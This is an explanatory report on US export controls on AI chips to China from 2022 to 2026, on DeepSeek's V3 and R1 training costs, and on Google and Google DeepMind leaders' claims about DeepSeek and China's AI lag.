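# Google and Google DeepMind leaders on DeepSeek and US chip export controls

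## The chip controls, DeepSeek and the Google executives

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that released two models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, which came close to the best American systems, apparently at a small fraction of the cost. At the time, the US government was deciding how tightly to restrict sales of advanced AI chips abroad. Some people concluded from DeepSeek's models that the restrictions had failed, and others that the United States needed stricter ones. Leaders of Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, spoke about both DeepSeek and the restrictions. Google has several interests in the matter because it competes with DeepSeek, designs its own AI chips, and rents out computing capacity as a cloud provider.

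### Chips and licences

A developer trains an AI model by passing large amounts of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, after each batch. Most of this work is multiplication. Graphics processors (GPUs), a market the American company Nvidia dominates, do many multiplications at once, and developers link thousands of them to train a large model. The chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of each chip. Running the finished model for users, called inference, requires additional chips, and memory speed often limits how fast the model runs. Compute is the usual word for this computing capacity, measured in chips or chip-hours.

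At a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations press briefing, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, former State Department official Chris McGuire explained why Washington chose to control chips. He thought China was about level with the United States, or ahead of it, in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. The United States had its biggest lead in computing power, he said, and China was poor at making the chips itself.

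US export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It keeps a control list that describes chips by their performance, and an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. If the chip and its destination fall under a control, or the buyer is on the Entity List, the seller must apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS decides with other agencies.

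Whether officials grant an export licence depends heavily on their starting position. Under a "presumption of denial" they expect to refuse, under a "presumption of approval" they expect to agree, and under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that officials can still grant a licence under a presumption of denial. The "chip bans" reported in newspapers are usually licence requirements with a presumption of denial.

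The controls also apply outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over goods that foreign firms make with US technology, software or equipment. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to firms with a Chinese headquarters or parent company, wherever the chips are going.

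### The controls on China, October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They covered supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips, including Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100. In response, Nvidia designed versions for China that fell just under the limits. One of these was the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. A single H800 did AI calculations as fast as an H100, but it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the 2022 threshold of 600.

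In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by requiring licences for chips just short of the 2022 thresholds, including the H800. In November Nvidia announced a replacement, the H20. It was another cut-down H100, this time with fewer computing cores but still with fast memory. That made it weak for training large models but fairly good for running them.

BIS kept tightening the controls until the end of the Biden administration. In December 2024 it restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and added 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations to the Entity List. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration abandoned that May, before companies had to comply.

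The new administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reversed itself three months later, as Becher (2025) reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August BIS approved the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out two possible legal obstacles to that arrangement: the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a statute forbids BIS to charge for licences. Meanwhile, the Chinese government raised security concerns about the H20.

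A larger change came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. Nvidia had not weakened this chip for the Chinese market. It is an H100 with more and faster memory, and at the time of the announcement it was the best of Nvidia's previous generation, behind only the Blackwell chips that Trump kept back. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that it was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would field nothing as capable until 2028. The approximate specifications of the three chips, in their server versions, show where Nvidia made its cuts:

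| | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (trillion 8-bit operations a second) | 1,980 | 300 | 1,980 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Link speed between chips (gigabytes a second) | 400 | 900 | 900 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the necessary rule change in its *News and Updates* on 13 January 2026, and the change took effect two days later. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and may send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory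 must test a sample of each shipment. The government's share was now 25%, which it collected as a tariff by having the chips pass through the United States.

BIS approved far more chips than China received. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* that companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and that BIS licensed more than 879,000 from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026. The article drew on records that a House committee released in November. The tables, dated 11 May, mark the licensed chips as "Approved, not shipped". Two months later Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

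Part of the delay was on the Chinese side. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, received their first H200s only in August 2026, because Beijing was granting import licences case by case. Both had to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

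The day before Kress spoke, BIS moved to restrict another way for Chinese companies to use advanced Nvidia chips. Companies that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them outside China, and TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026) describes firms that built data centres across Southeast Asia to sell this service. The new rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS had declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule since May 2025, and it used the new rule to remove most of the old one from the regulations.

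In December 2026, then, the main rules on AI chips and China are these:

- Sellers need a licence to send China anything more powerful than the H200 class, and BIS presumes denial.
- For the H200 and weaker controlled chips, BIS reviews each application to ship from the United States to China under the January conditions.
- Chinese-headquartered companies that want the chips delivered elsewhere face a presumption of denial.
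- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence because BIS sees a risk of diversion to China, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have a US headquarters.

BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, which is small for a modern data centre. Operators who were already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists withdraws the January policy on the H200, so a seller may still apply to ship it to China,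 whatever Nvidia decides.

### DeepSeek and its first releases

Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with the fund's money. The company was little known outside the field when it released V3, a large language model, on 26 December 2024. V3 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. DeepSeek reported that it had used 2,048 H800s and that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, a figure Hassabis later challenged.

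DeepSeek released R1 for free on 20 January 2025. It built the model on V3 and trained it to write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps a great deal in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model a few months earlier with o1, and DeepSeek reported scores for R1 close to o1's.

Investors took about a week to react. By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and that day Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 4%. Investors reasoned that if a laboratory could build a model this good with so few chips, the American technology companies might not need the vast numbers they were planning to buy.

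For the argument about export controls, the type of chip matters more than the share price. The Congressional Research Service also names the H800 as the chip DeepSeek used, and Nvidia could sell H800s to China without a licence until October 2023, fourteen months before V3 came out. If DeepSeek bought its chips before then, it broke no rule. V3 is therefore poor evidence about the tighter 2023 controls, which came too late to keep those chips out of China, but better evidence about the 2022 controls. BIS based its 2022 limit partly on the speed of links between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers found ways to train a strong model over slower links.

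### The Google executives

Of the Google executives, Demis Hassabis said the most about DeepSeek. He co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, kept leading it after Google bought it in 2014, and became head of Google DeepMind when Google merged DeepMind with another of its research groups in 2023. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures.

Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind throughout 2025 and stepped down in August 2026, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Some articles still give him his old title. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory as senior vice president, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). In October, The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons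 from nuclear industry* (2026) also called Hassabis co-founder and chair.

Kent Walker, a lawyer by training, is president of global affairs at Google and Alphabet. He oversees the company's legal work and its dealings with governments, so when he argues for or against a rule, he is normally giving the company's position. It is less certain that Hassabis speaks for the company, because he often answers interviewers as a scientist with his own views on a competitor's work.

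Ruth Porat is president and chief investment officer of Alphabet, and was its chief financial officer from 2015 to 2024. Her job includes the company's investments in data centres. She speaks about AI mostly in terms of economic competition between countries.

Google also gave its views on export controls in a 12-page document it sent to the White House on 13 March 2025. The document responded to a request for ideas for an AI Action Plan, the administration's statement of its AI policy. Because it went out in the company's name, it is a better guide to Google's position than a remark by any one executive.

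## Hassabis's claim that DeepSeek's training cost was exaggerated

Demis Hassabis spoke about DeepSeek twice in Paris in February 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia's record fall. He was there for the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies. He made different points at each appearance, though news reports often merge the two.

### The two appearances in Paris

On Sunday 9 February, Hassabis spoke at a Google event ahead of the summit. According to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*, he called DeepSeek's model "an impressive piece of work" and probably the best he had seen from China. He praised the company's "extremely good engineering" and said the model "changes things on a geopolitical scale". But he also said that "despite the hype, there's no actual new scientific advance", because DeepSeek had used known techniques. He added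 that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash models, which the company had just released to everyone, were more efficient than DeepSeek's.

The next day he turned to the money, in an interview with Bloomberg Television at the summit. Sun and Mackenzie (2025), in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*, report that he called the idea of a model for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". The longer quotation in BGR's *Google AI Chief Says DeepSeek's $6 Million Claim Is 'Exaggerated'* applies those words to "a lot of the claims", and comes straight after more praise for DeepSeek's team. His case had four parts:

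- DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of the final training run, "a fraction of the total cost".
- It seemed to have relied on some Western models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
- It was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve".
- Gemini was more efficient in terms of "training to performance or cost to performance".

Hassabis did not say which Western models he meant or give any figures for Gemini. His employer, Alphabet, also had an interest in the answer, since it had told investors six days earlier that it would spend about $75 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres. In 2026 he said the West had overreacted to DeepSeek.

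### What the $5.6 million covers

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published with the model. The company multiplied the hours its H800 chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

That is about 57 days of continuous work on 2,048 chips. Nearly all of it went to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. DeepSeek's model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in this stage.

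The rental price is notional, because DeepSeek runs most of its own data centres, but a different price would still give a cost of roughly the same size. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes $1.50 to $3 an hour for similar chips. At those prices, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

The costs DeepSeek left out matter far more, and the company was open about leaving them out. In its report, it says the total covers only the official training run, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design and train again to see what that part contributed. The total also excludes salaries and data collection.

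Hassabis was right about what the number measures, but DeepSeek had already stated this more than six weeks earlier. His criticism applies to how the press reported the number. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, wrote on 27 January that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million. The same article quotes an investor, Gavin Baker, who had found the exclusion in DeepSeek's paper and called the $6 million price tag wildly misleading. Specialists could miss the exclusion too. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* first said that the cited numbers were "not yet true", and its author later added a note that this referred to the public's reading of them, since DeepSeek had stated the limits itself.

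Many news reports also attached the figure to the wrong model. The $5.6 million is for V3, and DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on it, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. CTV News reported that this was the company's first estimate. DeepSeek's own updated version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the cost down at the same $2 an hour. Together with the V3 figures, it gives this account of the two models:

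| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a first version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Both models** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

Since R1 starts from V3, its $294,000 comes on top of V3's cost. Some headlines in September gave only the $294,000, which made R1 look about twenty times cheaper than it was. The January headlines of "under $6 million" for R1 were about right for the final runs of both models together, although nobody outside DeepSeek could have known that at the time.

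The R1 figure also leaves out DeepSeek's first trials of its method, which used A100 chips and a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. V3's post-training used outputs from an earlier model in the R1 series, but the listed V3 costs don't include training that model.

### What DeepSeek spent on everything else

DeepSeek has not published its total spending. The best-known outside estimate comes from *DeepSeek Debates*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. In a fuller accounting, they estimated the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, H800 and H20, and that it shared them with the hedge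 fund High-Flyer.

These estimates lend some support to Hassabis's claim, but they do not measure the cost of V3. DeepSeek and High-Flyer used the same chips for trading, research and serving users, and could keep using them for later models. The $1.6 billion is closer to the value of what a company had to own before it could carry out a successful $5.6 million training run.

Patel and colleagues thought about 10,000 of the chips were H100s, which fell under BIS's October 2022 export controls. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues said people making this claim had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper family. Sun and Mackenzie mention a US investigation into whether DeepSeek had got round the controls by buying through Singapore, but they do not report that Hassabis accused it of doing so.

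A better test of his phrase "a fraction of the total cost" is how other companies divide their computing budgets. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compared spending on final training runs with all spending on compute for research and development. For OpenAI in 2024, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that included only the run that produced each released model and excluded preparatory "derisking runs". For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the totals from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' size.

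| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

If DeepSeek's final runs took a similar share, V3 and R1 together would have needed between $26 million and $61 million of compute. This estimate is rough because the sample is only three companies, the error bars are wide, and the shares cover all the models a company released over about a year. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because it can learn from others what works. MiniMax's high share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not.

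Even at the top of that range, DeepSeek's models were cheap by American standards. Hassabis's correction multiplies the headline figure by perhaps five or ten, while OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on final training runs alone. But the correction weakens one argument against export controls, that a laboratory could now reach the frontier with a couple of thousand chips. DeepSeek needed a much larger stock of chips to work out how to train its model on 2,048. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had complained that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The paper nevertheless concludes from V3 that even very effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress, because better algorithms make up for some of the missing chips.

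### Whether DeepSeek distilled Western models

If DeepSeek trained its models on the answers of better ones, other companies had paid for part of the work, and the published cost would understate the cost of reaching the same level from scratch. Hassabis was repeating an already common suspicion. OpenAI had said that Chinese companies "are constantly trying to distill" leading American models, and Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data this way. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models.

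DeepSeek answered in September 2025. In response to a question from *Nature*'s referees, the company said that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but says it did not intentionally include such material in the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training. Outsiders cannot check these claims because DeepSeek has not released the data.

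DeepSeek's strongest evidence is its training method, which can be checked. To make R1-Zero, its researchers started from V3's base model and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers. The training program scored each answer, mainly on whether the final result was correct, and adjusted the model towards those that scored above the group's average. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. No other company's model supplies reasoning at any point in this training.

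Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI examples. But other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the recipe suggested that DeepSeek would not have needed any. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the company's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". The rebuttal still has a gap, because a base model trained on a lot of AI-written mathematics may be easier to train with this recipe.

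New accusations came in February 2026, when the American developer Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, aimed mostly at Claude's reasoning. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million.

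Anthropic competes with all three companies, but it was describing activity on its own service, where it can see the accounts. Its evidence makes it more believable that DeepSeek would distil a Western model on purpose, but does not establish that it did so for V3 or R1, the models Hassabis was talking about. DeepSeek has admitted that those two models had indirect exposure to OpenAI's outputs, but nobody has publicly shown the reliance that Hassabis alleged.

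### Whether DeepSeek was an outlier

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, because their methods improve. Hassabis's "efficiency curve" is this downward trend, and an outlier would be a model that fell far below it. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute required falls each year to a quarter of the previous year's level, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that it falls to a tenth.

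The strongest evidence against Hassabis is a comparison with Meta. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest of Meta's open-weight models, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on H100s and performed about as well as V3 or worse. That is eleven times V3's total, on better chips. Meta released its model only five months before V3, and the trend over that period accounts for a factor of about two, or two and a half at Amodei's rate.

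Most of the difference, though, comes from how many parameters each model uses per token. Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The ratio of 405 to 37 is also about eleven, and Meta and DeepSeek trained on similar amounts of text. Mixture-of-experts models existed well before V3, so this fits Hassabis's description of known techniques, well engineered. DeepSeek had also made the idea work at a scale where Meta had chosen not to use it.

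*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tests V3 against standard formulas for training cost. One of them, the "Chinchilla" rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. For V3 that is 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used. The formulas predict about 2.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported.

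By the same numbers, each H800 would have averaged about 290 trillion operations a second, some 15% of its top speed for 8-bit arithmetic. That is at the low end of the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, so DeepSeek's reported hours are believable. This supports Hassabis on efficiency, because V3 follows the usual laws, but it also undercuts any suggestion that DeepSeek invented its figure. But the formulas predict only cost, not whether V3 performed unusually well for the money.

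Later models make V3's training cost look less unusual. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took about 258,000 H800 hours and cost $530,000, more than DeepSeek reported for R1 but of the same order. Patel and colleagues had already written in January 2025 that DeepSeek was the first to reach its combination of cost and capability, and that costs might fall another fivefold by the end of the year. On that view, V3 was months ahead of its competitors on a curve of falling costs.

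Hassabis's remark that there was "no actual new scientific advance" is harder to defend. Patel and colleagues credited DeepSeek with innovations that leading laboratories had not yet achieved, and expected Western companies to copy them almost immediately. Their main example was multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation by about 93%. DeepSeek developed the technique itself, though it was already known by the time of V3 because DeepSeek had introduced it in an earlier model in May 2024. Sun told *Nature* that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 "one way or another". OpenAI and Google had built reasoning models before R1 and may have used similar methods, but they had not published a recipe that others could follow.

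### Whether Gemini was more efficient

Efficiency can refer to the cost of training a model or of running it for users, and almost all the evidence on Gemini is about running it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had made the narrower claim that Gemini was efficient to run on 4 February, five days before Hassabis's first appearance. According to the official transcript of Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call*, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked what the news from China meant for the long-term cost of AI. Pichai called DeepSeek "a tremendous team" that had done "very, very good work". He said Google's 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash Thinking models were among the most efficient available, "including comparing to DeepSeek's V3 and R1".

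Pichai judged models by the "Pareto frontier" of cost, performance and latency (the delay before a model responds). A model is on that frontier if no other model beats it on one of the three without being worse on another. He attributed Google's position to its control of the whole system, from its own chips, called TPUs, to the finished product. He argued that Alphabet was investing so much because falling costs would make more uses of AI worthwhile. In his answer, he did not dispute the $5.6 million figure or mention distillation.

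Prices at the time supported him. Patel and colleagues found that Flash Thinking, which Google had released a month before R1, was considerably cheaper for developers to use. It also beat R1 on the only three benchmarks Google had reported. Prices may not reflect costs, since a company can sell at a loss to win customers, but they thought this made the comparison more favourable to Google, because DeepSeek was probably charging no more than it cost to run its model, while Google was probably charging more than its costs.

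Another analyst on the call, from Barclays, asked how much less Google paid than other cloud providers to generate a million tokens. Pichai replied that the advantage was "effectively captured" in Google's prices, and gave no figure. Hassabis went further than Pichai by including training in the comparison, but offered no evidence for that part. DeepSeek had published its chip-hours, the price it assumed per chip-hour and a list of the costs it had left out. Google has not published equivalent information for Gemini 2.0, so outsiders cannot check Hassabis's claim that it was cheaper to train relative to its performance.

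## How far behind the United States Google's leaders place China

Between January 2025 and April 2026, three senior people at Google and Google DeepMind spoke publicly about the American lead over China in AI. Their estimates ranged from a few months to more than a year, partly because they were comparing different things. China can trail in the quality of its models, in inventing the methods behind better models, or in adoption by businesses and the public, and it can lead in one while trailing in another.

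| Date | Speaker | Quality of models | New methods | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Ruth Porat | US "a year plus ahead" | – | China level or slightly ahead |
| April 2025 | Kent Walker | US "a few months ahead" (he did not say in what) | – | – |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis | China "a matter of months" behind, then "six months or so" | Nothing from China comparable to the transformer | – |
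| April 2026 | Demis Hassabis | Chinese models "excellent", and leading among open ones | – | – |

### The estimates in order

Porat spoke in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1. In Bloomberg's *Alphabet CIO Porat Warns US Lead Over China on AI Not Guaranteed*, she said the West was ahead in both chips and models, but China was level or "a bit ahead" in how widely people use basic AI capabilities. She said heads of state had told her they would rather work with Washington on going digital, but would go ahead without it.

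Porat's figure was probably already too high for reasoning models, because R1 had come close to OpenAI's o1 only four months after o1's preview. She may not have seen R1's results when she spoke.

By April, Walker was saying that a lead once thought to be "a couple years" now looked like a few months. He was describing a change of opinion, so the drop does not mean that China had gained a year or more since Porat's interview. It is also unclear what he was measuring. *Google's Kent Walker Calls for Unified Standards on AI*, Washington AI Network's summary of the podcast on which he made the remark, connects it with China's 200,000 AI startups and hundreds of millions of users. Those numbers measure use, but a lead in months makes more sense for models, because anyone can check when a Chinese model matched an older American one. Walker was also urging the US government to adopt AI faster,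 which gave him a reason to stress how small the lead was.

Hassabis gave his first estimate on a CNBC podcast in January 2026. "Maybe they're only a matter of months behind," he said of Chinese developers, as quoted in Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*. Later that month he put the gap at "six months or so" and said that the West had overreacted to DeepSeek a year earlier. These remarks are compatible, since DeepSeek could be six months behind and still have caused more alarm than its results justified, as he had thought in Paris.

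His estimate described how far behind China was, but some reports treated it as a forecast. According to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he thought China would close the gap within months, and Neowin suggested much the same in its summary. But a six-month lag never closes if both countries improve at the same speed. Walker had already said "a few months" nine months earlier, so Google's estimates don't show that China was gaining during 2025. They are also too imprecise to show that it was falling further behind.

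Hassabis returned to the subject in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, an April 2026 talk to startup founders. He said that many Chinese models were excellent and that they were well ahead in open source (open-weight models). He thought it was important for the West to have its own open models and recommended Google's Gemma family, which he said was very competitive for its size. He did not name DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer, so his remarks should not be read as an assessment of V4, the large open-weight model DeepSeek released in 2026.

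None of the three explained how they arrived at their numbers, but outside assessments from 2026 are broadly consistent with Hassabis's. In April, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that China's top models trailed the best American ones by "several months or more". According to Horowitz's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek itself said that V4-Pro beat every other open-weight model but fell short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was also Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index cited in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight models were still some months behind the strongest American ones.

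These comparisons use released models, but laboratories have better ones in development. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said the public can use almost everything the frontier laboratories have, after "a delay of just a few months". A Chinese company that matches an American model six months after its release is therefore more than six months behind the laboratory that built it, unless the Chinese company delays its own releases by just as long.

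### Catching up and inventing

In the January podcast Hassabis cited Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) as proof that Chinese companies could reach the frontier of AI, but he doubted that they could advance it. His example of an advance was the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, in which a model works out how strongly each word in a text bears on the others. Almost all large language models use it, including DeepSeek's. He said China had produced nothing comparable and blamed "mindset" more than technology, according to TechCentral.ie. He considered China's engineers world-class, so he did not blame a lack of talent.

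American laboratories have not replaced the transformer since 2017 either, so China's failure to do so is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries. Reasoning models would have been a better example for his case, because OpenAI showed with o1 that they worked and DeepSeek followed.

DeepSeek has also produced methods that others copied. Its memory-saving form of attention, its published recipe for training R1, and DeepSeek Sparse Attention all date from before Hassabis's podcast. In a standard transformer, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces this work by selecting a limited number of earlier tokens for the full comparison. Chan says other Chinese laboratories, such as Z.ai, have adopted it, and that Moonshot has developed a different design that handles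 texts of up to a million tokens at much lower cost.

All of these methods make the transformer more efficient to train or run, and none has changed the field as much as the transformer did. Hassabis's claim therefore holds in its narrow form, but it would be wrong to conclude that Chinese companies only copy. Chan accepts that some of them have distilled American models on a large scale, and says that Google DeepMind has documented such campaigns. But he argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the Chinese laboratories' papers.

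How much this weakness matters depends on what AI still lacks. Hassabis told the Y Combinator audience that gradual improvements to today's techniques might be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, or that the field might still need "one or two big ideas". He put the odds at about 50-50. If today's techniques are enough, a company that is good at catching up doesn't need to invent a breakthrough like the transformer, and much will depend on who has the most compute. If the field needs new ideas, the country that finds them first gains an advantage, though perhaps a short one. Google published the transformer, for example, and its competitors built their businesses on it.

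Catching up also gets easier with time. In the same talk, Hassabis said that Google DeepMind expects to fit the abilities of a leading model into a very small one within six months to a year. Google has the advantage of full access to the models it distills, but his timetable suggests that no one should expect a lead of much more than six months over a capable competitor.

### Mindset or chips

There is strong evidence that a shortage of compute holds Chinese laboratories back. TechCentral.ie reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American giants within three to five years at less than 20%, citing the difference in computing infrastructure. Although Lin was predicting who would have the best models rather than who would invent the next transformer, he runs the kind of laboratory that Hassabis was describing.

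Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips are less energy-efficient.

Much of this is because China's chip factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print a chip's circuits. With older machines, the factories have to print the finest layers in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Even so, Chinese designers took 41% of their home market for AI chips in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023.

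Export controls only partly explain the shortage, because Chinese companies also have less money. Chan contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year, with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Without the controls, Chinese laboratories would have more compute but still much less than their American competitors.

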